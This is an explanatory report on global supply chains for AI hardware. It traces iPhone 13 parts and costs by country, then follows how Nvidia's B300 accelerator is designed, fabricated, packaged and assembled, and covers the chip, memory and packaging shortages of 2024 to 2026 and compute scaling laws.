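# Global supply chains for AI hardware and the dependence of frontier developers on advanced chips

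## Where the parts of an iPhone 13 come from

The supply chain for AI hardware is the network of companies that design, manufacture and assemble the chips on which AI models run. No country has all of it. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California. TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, using machines from suppliers that include ASML, a Dutch company with no competitor for its most advanced product. South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory beside the processor. The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, buy or rent these chips in large numbers and cannot make them alone. That dependence may give the governments of supplier countries leverage over AI development, and since 2022 the United States has tried to use it by restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

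The strength of the hold depends on who makes each part and how hard the part is to replace. The same industry makes the chips for phones and AI data centres, but a phone is an easier place to start because its costs are better known. In a teardown, analysts take apart each new iPhone, identify the components and estimate what Apple paid for them. Apple released the iPhone 13 in September 2021 in four versions: the 13 mini, the 13, the 13 Pro and the 13 Pro Max.

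### Chips, nodes and foundries

A chip is a small piece of silicon with an electronic circuit built into its surface. The circuit is made mostly of transistors, which are switches with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal of a transistor controls whether current passes between the other two. A handful of transistors wired together can perform a step of logic, such as giving a signal only when two inputs are both on, and enough of these steps together can add, multiply and store numbers. The iPhone 13's processor, the A15 Bionic, has about 15 billion transistors by Apple's count. TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, measured the A15's silicon at 8.58 by 12.55 millimetres in *What's inside the Apple iPhone 13 Pro Teardown?*. Together, these figures give roughly 140 million transistors per square millimetre.

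Shrinking transistors lets designers fit more of them into the same area and reduces the energy each one uses to switch. The industry divides its manufacturing methods into generations, called process nodes, and names each after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). TSMC made the A15 on a 5 nm process. The number once roughly matched a real dimension on the chip, but it is now only a label, and a smaller number means a newer and denser process.

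Until the 1980s most chip companies manufactured the chips they designed, as Intel went on doing for decades. Then engineers worked out standard rules for drawing a circuit, such as how thin a line may be and how close two lines may lie, and a designer who followed them no longer had to run the factory. Each generation of factory also cost more than the one before, and few designers sold enough chips to keep one busy. In 1987 Morris Chang founded TSMC to manufacture chips for other companies and sell none of its own. Such a manufacturer is called a foundry, and its customers that own no chip factories are called "fabless". A foundry can spread the cost of a factory over many customers' orders, which is why so few companies now do so much of the manufacturing. Apple is fabless, so its engineers in California design the iPhone 13's processor and TSMC manufactures it.

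### The main parts and their makers

In the 13 Pro that TechInsights opened, six gigabytes of working memory from the South Korean company SK hynix lay on top of the A15 processor in the same package.

The screens were South Korean too. Asia Electronics Industry's *Korean Makers Make Up About 30% of Apple iPhone 13 Series* reported that Samsung Display was to supply 77 million panels for the Pro and Pro Max, and LG Display 29 million for the two cheaper models. These were OLED panels, in which each pixel gives off its own light. The Pro and Pro Max panels needed a special layer of transistors behind the pixels, which only Samsung and LG could then produce, according to the same article. BOE, a Chinese competitor, had so far supplied iPhone panels only for refurbished iPhone 12s.

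LG Innotek, another South Korean firm, built the camera modules. It was the only supplier of the mechanism that moves the image sensor to offset hand shake, as KED Global's *S.Korean suppliers ride on Apple's smooth sailing* (2022) reported. Apple accounted for as much as 75% of LG Innotek's sales in 2021. The image sensors came from Sony, in Japan.

The suppliers of the iPhone 13's memory are harder to identify. A phone needs working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and flash storage, which keeps them. Asia Electronics Industry attributed 80% of the iPhone 13's memory by value to Samsung and SK hynix and the other 20% to Micron, an American company. Those figures exclude Kioxia of Japan, but TechInsights found a Kioxia flash chip in the 13 Pro it examined, so the percentages may cover only working memory. Apple buys flash from several companies (KED Global names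 Samsung and SK hynix), so two phones of the same model can contain different makers' chips.

The modem, which connects the phone to the mobile network, came from Qualcomm in San Diego, a fabless company like Apple. Asia Electronics Industry attributes 60% of the battery supply to ATL, which it describes as Chinese, and 40% to two South Korean firms. ATL does make its batteries largely in China, but it belongs to TDK, a Japanese company. Statista lists Sunwoda, a Chinese company, as a battery supplier for the 13 Pro. Corning, an American company, supplied the glass. Many of the small chips that manage power and radio signals were also American, and a few came from NXP in the Netherlands and STMicroelectronics in Switzerland.

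Final assembly took place mostly in China, and the biggest assembler was Foxconn, which is Taiwanese.

### What the parts cost

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei took the phone apart with Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a research company in Tokyo. They estimated that the parts of a 13 Pro Max with 256 gigabytes of storage cost Apple $438, or 36.5% of the retail price, according to iMore's *Apple sacrificing iPhone 13 profits to improve performance, report finds*. The display was the most expensive part at $105. The cameras cost $77 and the A15 chip about $45. Ten years earlier, parts had made up 23% of an iPhone's selling price, according to Display Daily's summary of the teardown, *Inside the iPhone 13*. The rest of the price also has to cover research and development, shipping and other expenses, so it is not all profit, as SamMobile (2021) pointed out about a similar estimate.

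Nikkei also broke down the cost of the parts by country. *"Disassembling iPhone 14"... How Much Has the Cost Increased*, a report by Jeong, lists Nikkei's figures for the 13 Pro Max beside those for the next year's model. Each dollar amount below is a country's percentage multiplied by the phone's total parts cost.

| Country | 13 Pro Max, $438 | 14 Pro Max, $501 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30.4% ($133) | 24.8% ($124) |
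| United States | 22.6% ($99) | 32.4% ($162) |
| Japan | 14.5% ($64) | 10.9% ($55) |
| Taiwan | 8.4% ($37) | 7.2% ($36) |
| China | 4.5% ($20) | 3.8% ($19) |
| Other or unassigned | 19.6% ($86) | 20.9% ($105) |

The 30% figure for South Korea's share of iPhone 13 parts appears reliable, because Asia Electronics Industry and KED Global both report about the same share for the iPhone 13 series, up from 27% for the iPhone 12.

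The total is less certain. AppleInsider's *iPhone 13 Pro costs Apple $21 more to build* reported that TechInsights put the cost of the 13 Pro at $570. That is $132 more than Nikkei's figure for the Pro Max, which is a larger phone. TechInsights describes the phone it costed as having 256 gigabytes of storage, the same as Nikkei's, so storage does not explain the difference. AppleInsider had assumed that the $570 was for a 128-gigabyte phone.

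Part of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 11 Pro Max Teardown* includes $21 for final assembly and testing and $7.50 for supporting materials, whereas Nikkei describes its total as the cost of parts. If TechInsights costed the 13 Pro in the same way, that accounts for perhaps $30 of the gap. Most of the rest must come from the prices they assign to parts. TechInsights valued the processor of the iPhone 11 Pro Max at $64, and Nikkei valued the A15, two generations newer, at $45. Neither has seen Apple's contracts. *iPhone 13 Pro supposedly costs slightly more to build* cautions that such estimates rest on standard market rates, and that a customer of Apple's size probably pays less. Timing matters as well. CCS Insight's *Inside the Apple iPhone 13* reports that a global chip shortage had pushed up component costs over the previous year.

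Comparisons within one firm's estimates are therefore more reliable than any total. A consistent error in Nikkei's prices, for example, has less effect on its finding that the display cost more than twice as much as the processor, or that one country's share rose from one year to the next.

### Four meanings of "where it comes from"

China accounts for less than 5% of the iPhone 13 in the table, though most people would call the phone Chinese-made. The figure is correct, but "comes from" has at least four meanings, and China's share depends on which one is meant.

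The place of assembly is where workers put the finished product together. Trade statistics are largely based on it, so the US counts an iPhone shipped from Zhengzhou to Los Angeles as an import from China at its full factory cost. The place of manufacture is where a particular part is made, and it has to be traced separately for each part. The supplier's home country is where the company that sold the part has its headquarters, which may be far from the factory. Value added is the part of the price that a country or company created itself, excluding what it bought from others. If LG Innotek sells a camera module for $77 and paid Sony and other suppliers $40 (an invented figure) for the components, its value added is $37.

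Nikkei's table is closest to the third meaning, the supplier's home country, but how the newspaper assigned particular parts has to be inferred. It cannot have credited South Korea with both the whole display and the whole camera system, because together they cost $182 and South Korea's entire share was $133. Nikkei probably credited some of the camera system's cost to Japan, for Sony's sensors.

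Apple designed the A15 in California and TSMC made it in Taiwan, but its cost is counted toward the US share in Nikkei's figures. The next processor, the A16, cost $110, which Jeong says was 2.4 times the price of the A15. That puts the A15 at about $46, in line with the $45 in the earlier reports. Taiwan's share of the whole 13 Pro Max was $37, so it cannot include the A15.

The year-to-year change suggests that the table attributes the processor's cost to the United States. The processor became about $64 more expensive between the two models, while the American amount rose by $63 and Taiwan's hardly changed. This fits Nikkei's explanation, reported in iClarified's *iPhone 14 Pro Production Costs Significantly Higher Than Previous Models [Report]* (2022), that a larger share of "Apple-made components" had raised the American percentage. Apple did not manufacture any of these components.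 Reading the table as a list of where parts were manufactured would miss Taiwan's main contribution and make it seem less important to the iPhone than Japan.

Economists found the same problem in trade statistics. In *How the iPhone Widens the United States Trade Deficit*, Xing and Detert (2010) studied the iPhone 3G, which Apple was selling in 2009. Its parts came from eight companies in South Korea, Japan, Germany and the United States, according to a summary of the study in Chicago Policy Review's *iFlating the U.S. Trade Deficit with China* (2011). Assembly in China accounted for $6.50, or 3.6%, of the $178.96 manufacturing cost. Official statistics nevertheless counted the phone as adding $1.9 billion to the American trade deficit with China in 2009. Counting only the assembly work would have reduced that to about $73 million. Even the $6.50 could be assigned either to China, where the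 phone was assembled, or to Taiwan, the home country of the assembler, Foxconn.

China's share had grown by the time of the iPhone X in 2017. Xing (2020), in *How the iPhone Widens the U.S. Trade Deficit with China*, found that Chinese companies contributed 25.4% of that phone's value added, while Japan, South Korea and other economies contributed about 45%. According to Xing (2019), in *How the iPhone widens the US trade deficit with China*, each iPhone X shipped to the United States added $332.75 to the deficit with China by the usual method and $104 by value added. Dedrick, Linden and Kraemer, in *The guts of an Apple iPhone show exactly what Trump gets wrong* (2019), put the first figure at about $370. These figures rest on estimates of the underlying costs.

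Xing's percentage is also approximate because it comes from a bill of materials, which lists the price and supplier of each part. A full account of value added would require subtracting the value of imported inputs from the price of every part, down to the silicon wafers and the machines in TSMC's factories, and no iPhone teardown is that detailed.

### How sourcing had changed by 2026

India's share of iPhone assembly has grown substantially since the iPhone 13. Reuters' *India Proposes Extending Tax Breaks For Contract Manufacturing* (2026) reported that Counterpoint Research expected India to make 26% of the world's iPhones in 2026, up from 6% four years earlier. Less of the phone's value has moved there. Business Today's *India assembles 1 in 4 iPhones* (2026) described assembly as only a small share of what the phone is worth. Across all phones, not just iPhones, Huxiu's *印度电子制造想崛起，应该学习中国从组装起步*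 (2026) put local value at 18 to 20% for those made in India and 38 to 40% for those made in China.

Those Indian percentages are rising from a low base. Indian factories used to import circuit boards with every chip already in place, but now they buy bare boards and mount the chips themselves. The government has approved projects to make displays, cameras and batteries, and wants local value to reach 35 to 40% by 2030. Huxiu argues that parts makers follow assembly because makers of screens or battery cells want to be near their customers, and that China began the same way. The iPhone studies support this for China. Memory and processors are the exception so far, as India still imports both.

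The split by suppliers' home country has changed less. TechSpot's *iPhone 15 Pro Max cost Apple 12% more in parts* reported that Nikkei attributed about 33% of that phone's parts cost to American companies, 29% to South Korean companies and 10% to Japanese companies. South Korean companies had regained most of the share they lost with the iPhone 14.

The total cost of the parts has grown. Before the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale, Counterpoint estimated that the Pro Max's parts could cost nearly $300 more because of higher memory prices, a new camera and a 2 nm processor, according to iClarified's *iPhone 18 Pro Max BoM Could Jump Nearly $300* (2026). Lovejoy (2026) reports in *The iPhone 18 Pro will cost Apple 38% more in parts* that TrendForce, another research firm, expected the 18 Pro's parts to cost 38% more.

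### A small cost can hide a large dependence

The parts bill, with the display at the top and assembly near the bottom, does not rank items by importance. A price reflects what the supplier spent and how hard the buyer could bargain, but it does not show what the buyer would do if the supplier stopped delivering.

Final assembly and the processor each account for a small share of an iPhone's cost. Final assembly and testing cost $21 for the iPhone 11 Pro Max, about 4% of TechInsights' total, and the A15 made up about a tenth of Nikkei's parts bill for the 13 Pro Max. Apple and its contractors moved a fifth of the world's iPhone assembly to India in four years, but processor production has not moved in a similar way. According to Jeong's report on the Nikkei teardown, only Samsung and TSMC can produce a chip like the A16. Apple also could not simply have sent the A15's design to Samsung, because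 engineers lay out a circuit to fit one foundry's process. When Apple used both foundries for its A9 processor in 2015, its engineers had to lay out the chip twice.

Replacing a supplier can take years, even for one of the richest companies in the world. Apple bought most of Intel's phone modem business in 2019 to stop depending on Qualcomm, but the first iPhone with an Apple modem, a chip that TSMC also makes, didn't go on sale until 2025.

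An essential part gives its supplier power over the buyer only if the buyer can't easily get it elsewhere. A phone can't run without a battery, which TechInsights priced at $10.50 for the iPhone 11 Pro Max, but Apple had several battery suppliers for the iPhone 13 and could have shifted orders among them. Only TSMC made the A15 chip. It cost about $46, and the other $392 worth of components would not have made a working phone without it.

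## How an AI chip is made, and by whom

Nvidia's B300, on sale since 2025, is an AI accelerator, a chip designed to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia sells it as one chip, but it is a package of more than a hundred dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from wafers. Two are processor dies made by TSMC, which also made the iPhone 13's processor, and the rest are memory dies in eight stacks. The work of making the B300 takes place in Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

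### What makes a chip advanced for AI

An advanced chip is one made with a leading-edge process. Some phone chips also meet that definition, but the B300 has far more silicon, and Nvidia uses that silicon differently. TSMC makes the B300 with a process called 4NP, a refinement of the 5 nm generation that produced the A15 phone chip in 2021. Nvidia counts 208 billion transistors on the B300's two processor dies. Chip-printing machines can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, so the two dies hold at least 120 million transistors per square millimetre, not far from the A15's 140 million.

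An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a chip multiplies these weights by the input and adds up the results. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so accelerators use much of their area for thousands of small circuits that work on them at once. Accelerators also save space by using short numbers, since a circuit that multiplies four-bit numbers is much smaller than one for sixteen-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the B300 at about 15 quadrillion four-bit operations per second.

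The processor can use that speed only if the weights arrive fast enough. Suppose a model's weights fill 240 gigabytes and the chip needs all of them to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. The B300's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes 0.03 seconds. If each weight takes four bits, the model has 480 billion of them, and multiplying and adding each one once takes about a trillion operations. The processor could finish those in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so it would spend over 99% of its time waiting for the memory. Operators reduce this waste by answering many users in one pass through the weights, but memory speed still limits how fast each user receives tokens.

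This is why accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory right beside the processor. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, about twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data release from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. For comparison, the iPhone 13 Pro has six gigabytes of ordinary memory.

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers split them across many, and the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between them were slow, added chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's own links carry 1.8 terabytes per second to and from each B300, about nine times as much as the network port that leads out of the rack.

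### Design and design software

Nvidia's engineers write code that describes what each block of circuitry should do. Design software turns the code into logic gates, places them on the die, routes the wires between them and checks the result against TSMC's rules for its manufacturing process. The engineers need this software because nobody could place 208 billion transistors by hand. A mistake that the checks miss can delay the chip by months, because the factory has to make a corrected version from the start.

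Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts the American share of this software at 96%, using market data from about 2021. The main sellers are Synopsys and Cadence, both in California. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. American companies had 52% of that market, and Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, had 43%. The general-purpose processor that Nvidia pairs with the B300 uses Arm's designs.

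Lin doubts that this gives the United States lasting control over design. Software is easier to copy and move than factory equipment, and companies in China, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe already design logic chips. Nvidia's largest customers also design accelerators, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia is still by far the biggest designer. Epoch AI estimates that its share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

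### Wafers and photoresist

TSMC begins with a blank wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. To make one, a supplier melts extremely pure silicon, draws a single crystal out of the melt and saws it into slices. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, sell about half of the world's wafers, and companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea sell most of the rest. The furnaces for growing crystals also come from few suppliers, but Lin considers them a weaker point of control, because they are simple enough for other countries to build.

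Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats the wafer before printing, is hard to replace. It has to react to very little light and still leave sharp edges a few nanometres apart, and suppliers spend years adjusting each formula to a customer's process. Most of it comes from four Japanese companies: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

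Lithography is the step that prints the circuit. A machine projects a shrunken image of a pattern onto the photoresist, one small area at a time, and the pattern comes from a plate called a mask. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics gather, and k₁ stands for everything else engineers can improve. With k₁ at 0.3, a machine using deep ultraviolet light (193 nm, aperture 1.35) prints features of about 43 nm, and one using extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV (13.5 nm, aperture 0.33), prints features of about 12 nm. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with deep ultraviolet light by exposing a layer several times, but this requires more masks and steps and causes more errors.

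No lamp or ordinary laser produces enough light at 13.5 nm, so ASML makes it from tin. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 millionths of a metre wide, through a vacuum at 70 metres per second. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes how a weak laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one vaporises it into plasma, which gives off the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. The plasma reaches 220,000 °C, according to World of Photonics, a trade fair for the laser industry.

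The laser comes from Trumpf, a family-owned German company. It amplifies a pulse of a few watts more than 10,000 times in five stages, as explained in Trumpf's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*. Trumpf's next model has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons, according to Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*.

Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the light travels through a vacuum and mirrors focus it instead of lenses. Zeiss, another German company, makes the mirrors. It has supplied the optics for every ASML lithography machine since the late 1980s, and each component has to be within a nanometre of its correct position, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, roughly the number between the tin and the wafer, about 2% would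 be left (0.7 to the eleventh power). ASML does not disclose the real figure, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. Because of these losses, the source has to be very bright, and ASML plans to double the number of droplets to 100,000 a second.

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It depends on Zeiss and Trumpf, two of its 5,100 suppliers, for parts it cannot easily get elsewhere. Most layers of a chip do not need EUV, and ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan to supply the machines for those layers.

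### Fabrication at TSMC

Printing is one of several steps that build a layer. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with photoresist, print the pattern, bake and develop it, and etch away the uncovered film with reactive gases. They may also fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, and then strip off the resist. The factory repeats this for every layer. According to ASML, turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

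Each kind of machine has its own small group of suppliers, mostly American and Japanese. These are Lin's shares, again from about 2021:

| Equipment or input | What it does | Share by country |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Print the finest layers | Netherlands 100% |
| Deep ultraviolet immersion machines | Print less fine layers | Netherlands 91%, Japan 9% |
| Advanced photomasks | Carry the pattern to be printed | Japan 53%, US 40%, Taiwan 7% |
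| Resist processing tools | Coat and develop photoresist | Japan 96% |
| Plasma deposition tools | Add thin films | US 91% |
| Conductor etching tools | Cut patterns in conducting layers | US 84%, Japan 16% |
| Dielectric etching tools | Cut patterns in insulating layers | Japan 60%, US 36% |
| Wet etching and cleaning tools | Remove leftover material | Japan 72%, US 16% |

A leading-edge factory needs a high yield, the fraction of dies that work, as well as the right machines. Yield is TSMC's advantage, and a high yield is much harder to achieve for the B300 than for a phone chip. If a process leaves one fatal defect per ten square centimetres, scattered at random, the chance that a die of A square centimetres has none is e^(−A/10). That is 90% for the A15 phone chip, at 1.08 square centimetres, and 45% for a die of 8 square centimetres, about the size of each B300 processor die. The larger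 die also takes up more than seven times as much of the wafer. Designers recover some of the loss by building in spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, but accelerators would still be very expensive to make at a foundry with twice as many defects.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's chip manufacturing at advanced nodes. Samsung and Intel are the other companies with comparable processes. Most of TSMC's leading-edge factories are in Taiwan. TSMC has also begun making dies in Arizona for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300, but some Arizona wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

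### Stacked memory

HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the kind of working memory that phones and laptops use. The B300 has eight stacks, each with twelve layers of three gigabytes, for 36 gigabytes per stack and 288 in all. The manufacturer grinds each die thinner than a human hair, runs thousands of vertical copper connections through it and bonds the layers over a base die that communicates with the processor.

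One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so small failure rates add up quickly. If each layer went on correctly 99% of the time, only 89% of twelve-layer stacks would work. The layers also trap heat.

Only three companies make HBM in large volumes for these accelerators: South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the market by revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung caught up with the newest version, HBM4, partly by using a more advanced DRAM process than its competitors. It also makes its own base dies on a 4 nm process, whereas SK hynix buys them from TSMC.

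Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix in HBM sales. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, as reported in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein based this on export statistics from the regions where the companies have plants, so the estimate is rough and the ranking uncertain. SK hynix had trouble with signal timing in HBM4, which delayed approval by customers. Two of the three suppliers have changed places, or nearly so, within about a year, but no fourth company has entered the market.

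### Packaging and substrates

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies sit side by side on a thin layer of wiring called an interposer. Its wires are fine and close enough to fit thousands of connections between the processor and each memory stack, far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry. The B300 uses a version of CoWoS with small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies meet.

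The dies, the interposer and the base below expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package tends to warp and crack its connections. A failure at this stage is costly because it can destroy two good processor dies and eight stacks of memory. The A15 needed none of this because its package was much smaller and had far fewer connections.

TSMC does most of this work itself, in Taiwan. Shortages have led customers to look at alternatives from Intel, Amkor (an American packaging company) and UMC (another Taiwanese foundry), according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

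The finished assembly sits on a substrate, a small multilayered board that spreads out the connections so they can be soldered to an ordinary circuit board. Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan are among the largest substrate makers. Nearly all high-end substrates use an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. Like the iPhone's processor, the film is a small part of the product's cost, but manufacturers depend heavily on it.

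### Server assembly

Nvidia's main product for frontier developers is a rack of 72 B300s with 36 general-purpose processors, thousands of copper cables and liquid cooling. It draws well over 100 kilowatts and produces more heat than air can easily carry away. Three Taiwanese contractors, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most of these racks, in places including Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. Foxconn has estimated its share of the AI server market at about 40%.

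Assembling a rack is harder than assembling a phone, since a single leak or bad cable can stop 72 expensive chips. Assembly is still the easiest stage to relocate, because several companies can do it and none needs a leading-edge factory. Shortages of parts other than the chip can also delay it. Broadcom, which helps Google and others develop accelerators, has named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on supply, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

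### How much of the supply AI chips use

Epoch AI estimated that accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the output of advanced logic dies, meaning processors made at 3 to 5 nm.

Epoch estimated the supply of logic dies by dividing TSMC's revenue from those nodes by an estimated price per wafer and scaling the result up to include other foundries. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It estimated the HBM supply at $31.6 billion, starting from Micron's public figures for the size of the market. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch interpolated linearly between outside year-end estimates, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

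On the demand side, Epoch estimated how many accelerators each company sold, adjusted Nvidia's and AMD's numbers for changes in inventory, and worked out how much silicon and memory each chip contains. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, it gave each one a range, ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and reported the median result.

The timing matters because a chip uses up its inputs months before it ships. Epoch assumes that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment and packages them about 8 weeks before. A B300 that ships on 4 December 2026 would follow roughly this schedule:

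| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| About 14 August | TSMC makes the processor dies |
| Before 9 October | The memory stacks arrive |
| About 9 October | TSMC packages processor and memory together |
| 4 December | The chip ships |

For the same reason, Epoch compared 2025 chips with logic wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025. The lags also limit how fast supply can respond. A packaging line that opens on 4 December cannot add to shipments until about the end of January, even if every other part is ready.

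The two 90% figures could be off by several points. Epoch measured HBM in dollars, which overstates the memory used by any company that paid more than average per gigabyte. Its May 2026 data release puts the four companies' share of CoWoS at 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded capacity, and their share of logic at about 11%. It is much more certain that AI chips used a far larger share of HBM and CoWoS than of leading-edge wafers. Even if their share of those wafers were 18% instead of 12%, it would still be less than a fifth.

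Phones, laptops and network equipment used most of the other wafers. An AI company that needed more wafers in 2025 could outbid a phone maker for them, since both buy from the same foundry. It could not get more packaging or HBM this way, because hardly anyone outside AI was buying them, so the industry had to wait for new capacity.

### The shortages of 2024 to 2026

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits total output. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and the four designers took nearly all the CoWoS wafers TSMC could produce. TSMC responded by expanding its capacity from about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. AsiaAI.FYI, summarising a Taiwanese report, puts capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028.

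Memory became the bottleneck during 2025. New accelerators carried much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the four designers' share of it jumped. Part of that jump came from a change of customers, since Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before American export controls closed that market. By May 2026, all three suppliers had effectively sold out. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

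The shortage then spread to ordinary memory. According to Micron, HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as standard DRAM, so each wafer used to make HBM for AI chips takes a good deal of memory from the rest of the market. Data centres also need large amounts of standard DRAM. DRAM revenue reached about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped grew by only about 4%, so nearly all of the growth came from higher prices (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the quarter and has long-term contracts with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*).

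Phone makers buy from the same memory factories, which is one reason analysts expected the parts of the iPhone 18 Pro to cost so much more. The research firm TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices, including HBM, would rise another 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. TrendForce expected prices to rise more slowly than before, partly because phone and PC makers could hardly afford further increases.

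Packaging remained in short supply despite the expansion. TSMC was considering a 20% price rise for CoWoS in October 2026, and the wait for packaging equipment had stretched to eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Orders that TSMC could not take went to other foundries and packaging companies. Chen (2026) reported in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that by July even factories making older kinds of chips were raising prices.

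War also disrupted the supply of helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers during etching and for other purposes. They have no good substitute for it. About 30% of the world's supply had been cut off since the start of the Iran war (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases raised its helium prices by more than 30% in July. By then the United States had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). Buyers had replaced a dominant helium supplier within months, which nobody could do with TSMC or ASML.

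Leading-edge wafers were the input that AI companies could still get in 2025 by outbidding others, but by late 2026 they had also run short. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm lines were full in the third quarter and that Nvidia and Apple held most of the capacity. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves from 4NP to 3 nm, which adds to the competition for those lines. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in December TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers he had no spare wafers and blamed a lack of chipmaking tools. The heads of the toolmakers ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials were in the room.

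ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). In October it told investors that this would not meet demand in either year and that it was looking into a further expansion. Memory makers now account for about half of its sales, so they compete with TSMC for the same machines. ASML can increase production only gradually, partly because it has to wait for Zeiss and Trumpf (heise online, *Lithography systems*).

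## Why frontier AI developers depend on advanced chips

Frontier developers kept ordering more chips in 2026 despite shortages and rising prices. The usual explanation is that more compute produces more capable models, the compute has to come from accelerators, older or weaker accelerators are poor substitutes, and the developers cannot make their own. All four claims are largely true, though developers can still use older chips at high cost.

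### What more compute buys

Researchers at OpenAI put the link between compute and capability into a formula in 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. They found that the loss fell smoothly as compute grew:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of text:

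total operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that, for a given amount of computation, developers had been building models with too many weights and training them on too little text. The paper's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6×10^23 operations. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

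A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but developers can infer little from an 11% lower loss about what the model will be able to do. The gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also became less impressive. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with far more compute than GPT-4 and released it in February 2025. GPT-5 replaced it six months later and, by Epoch AI's estimate, took less compute to train.

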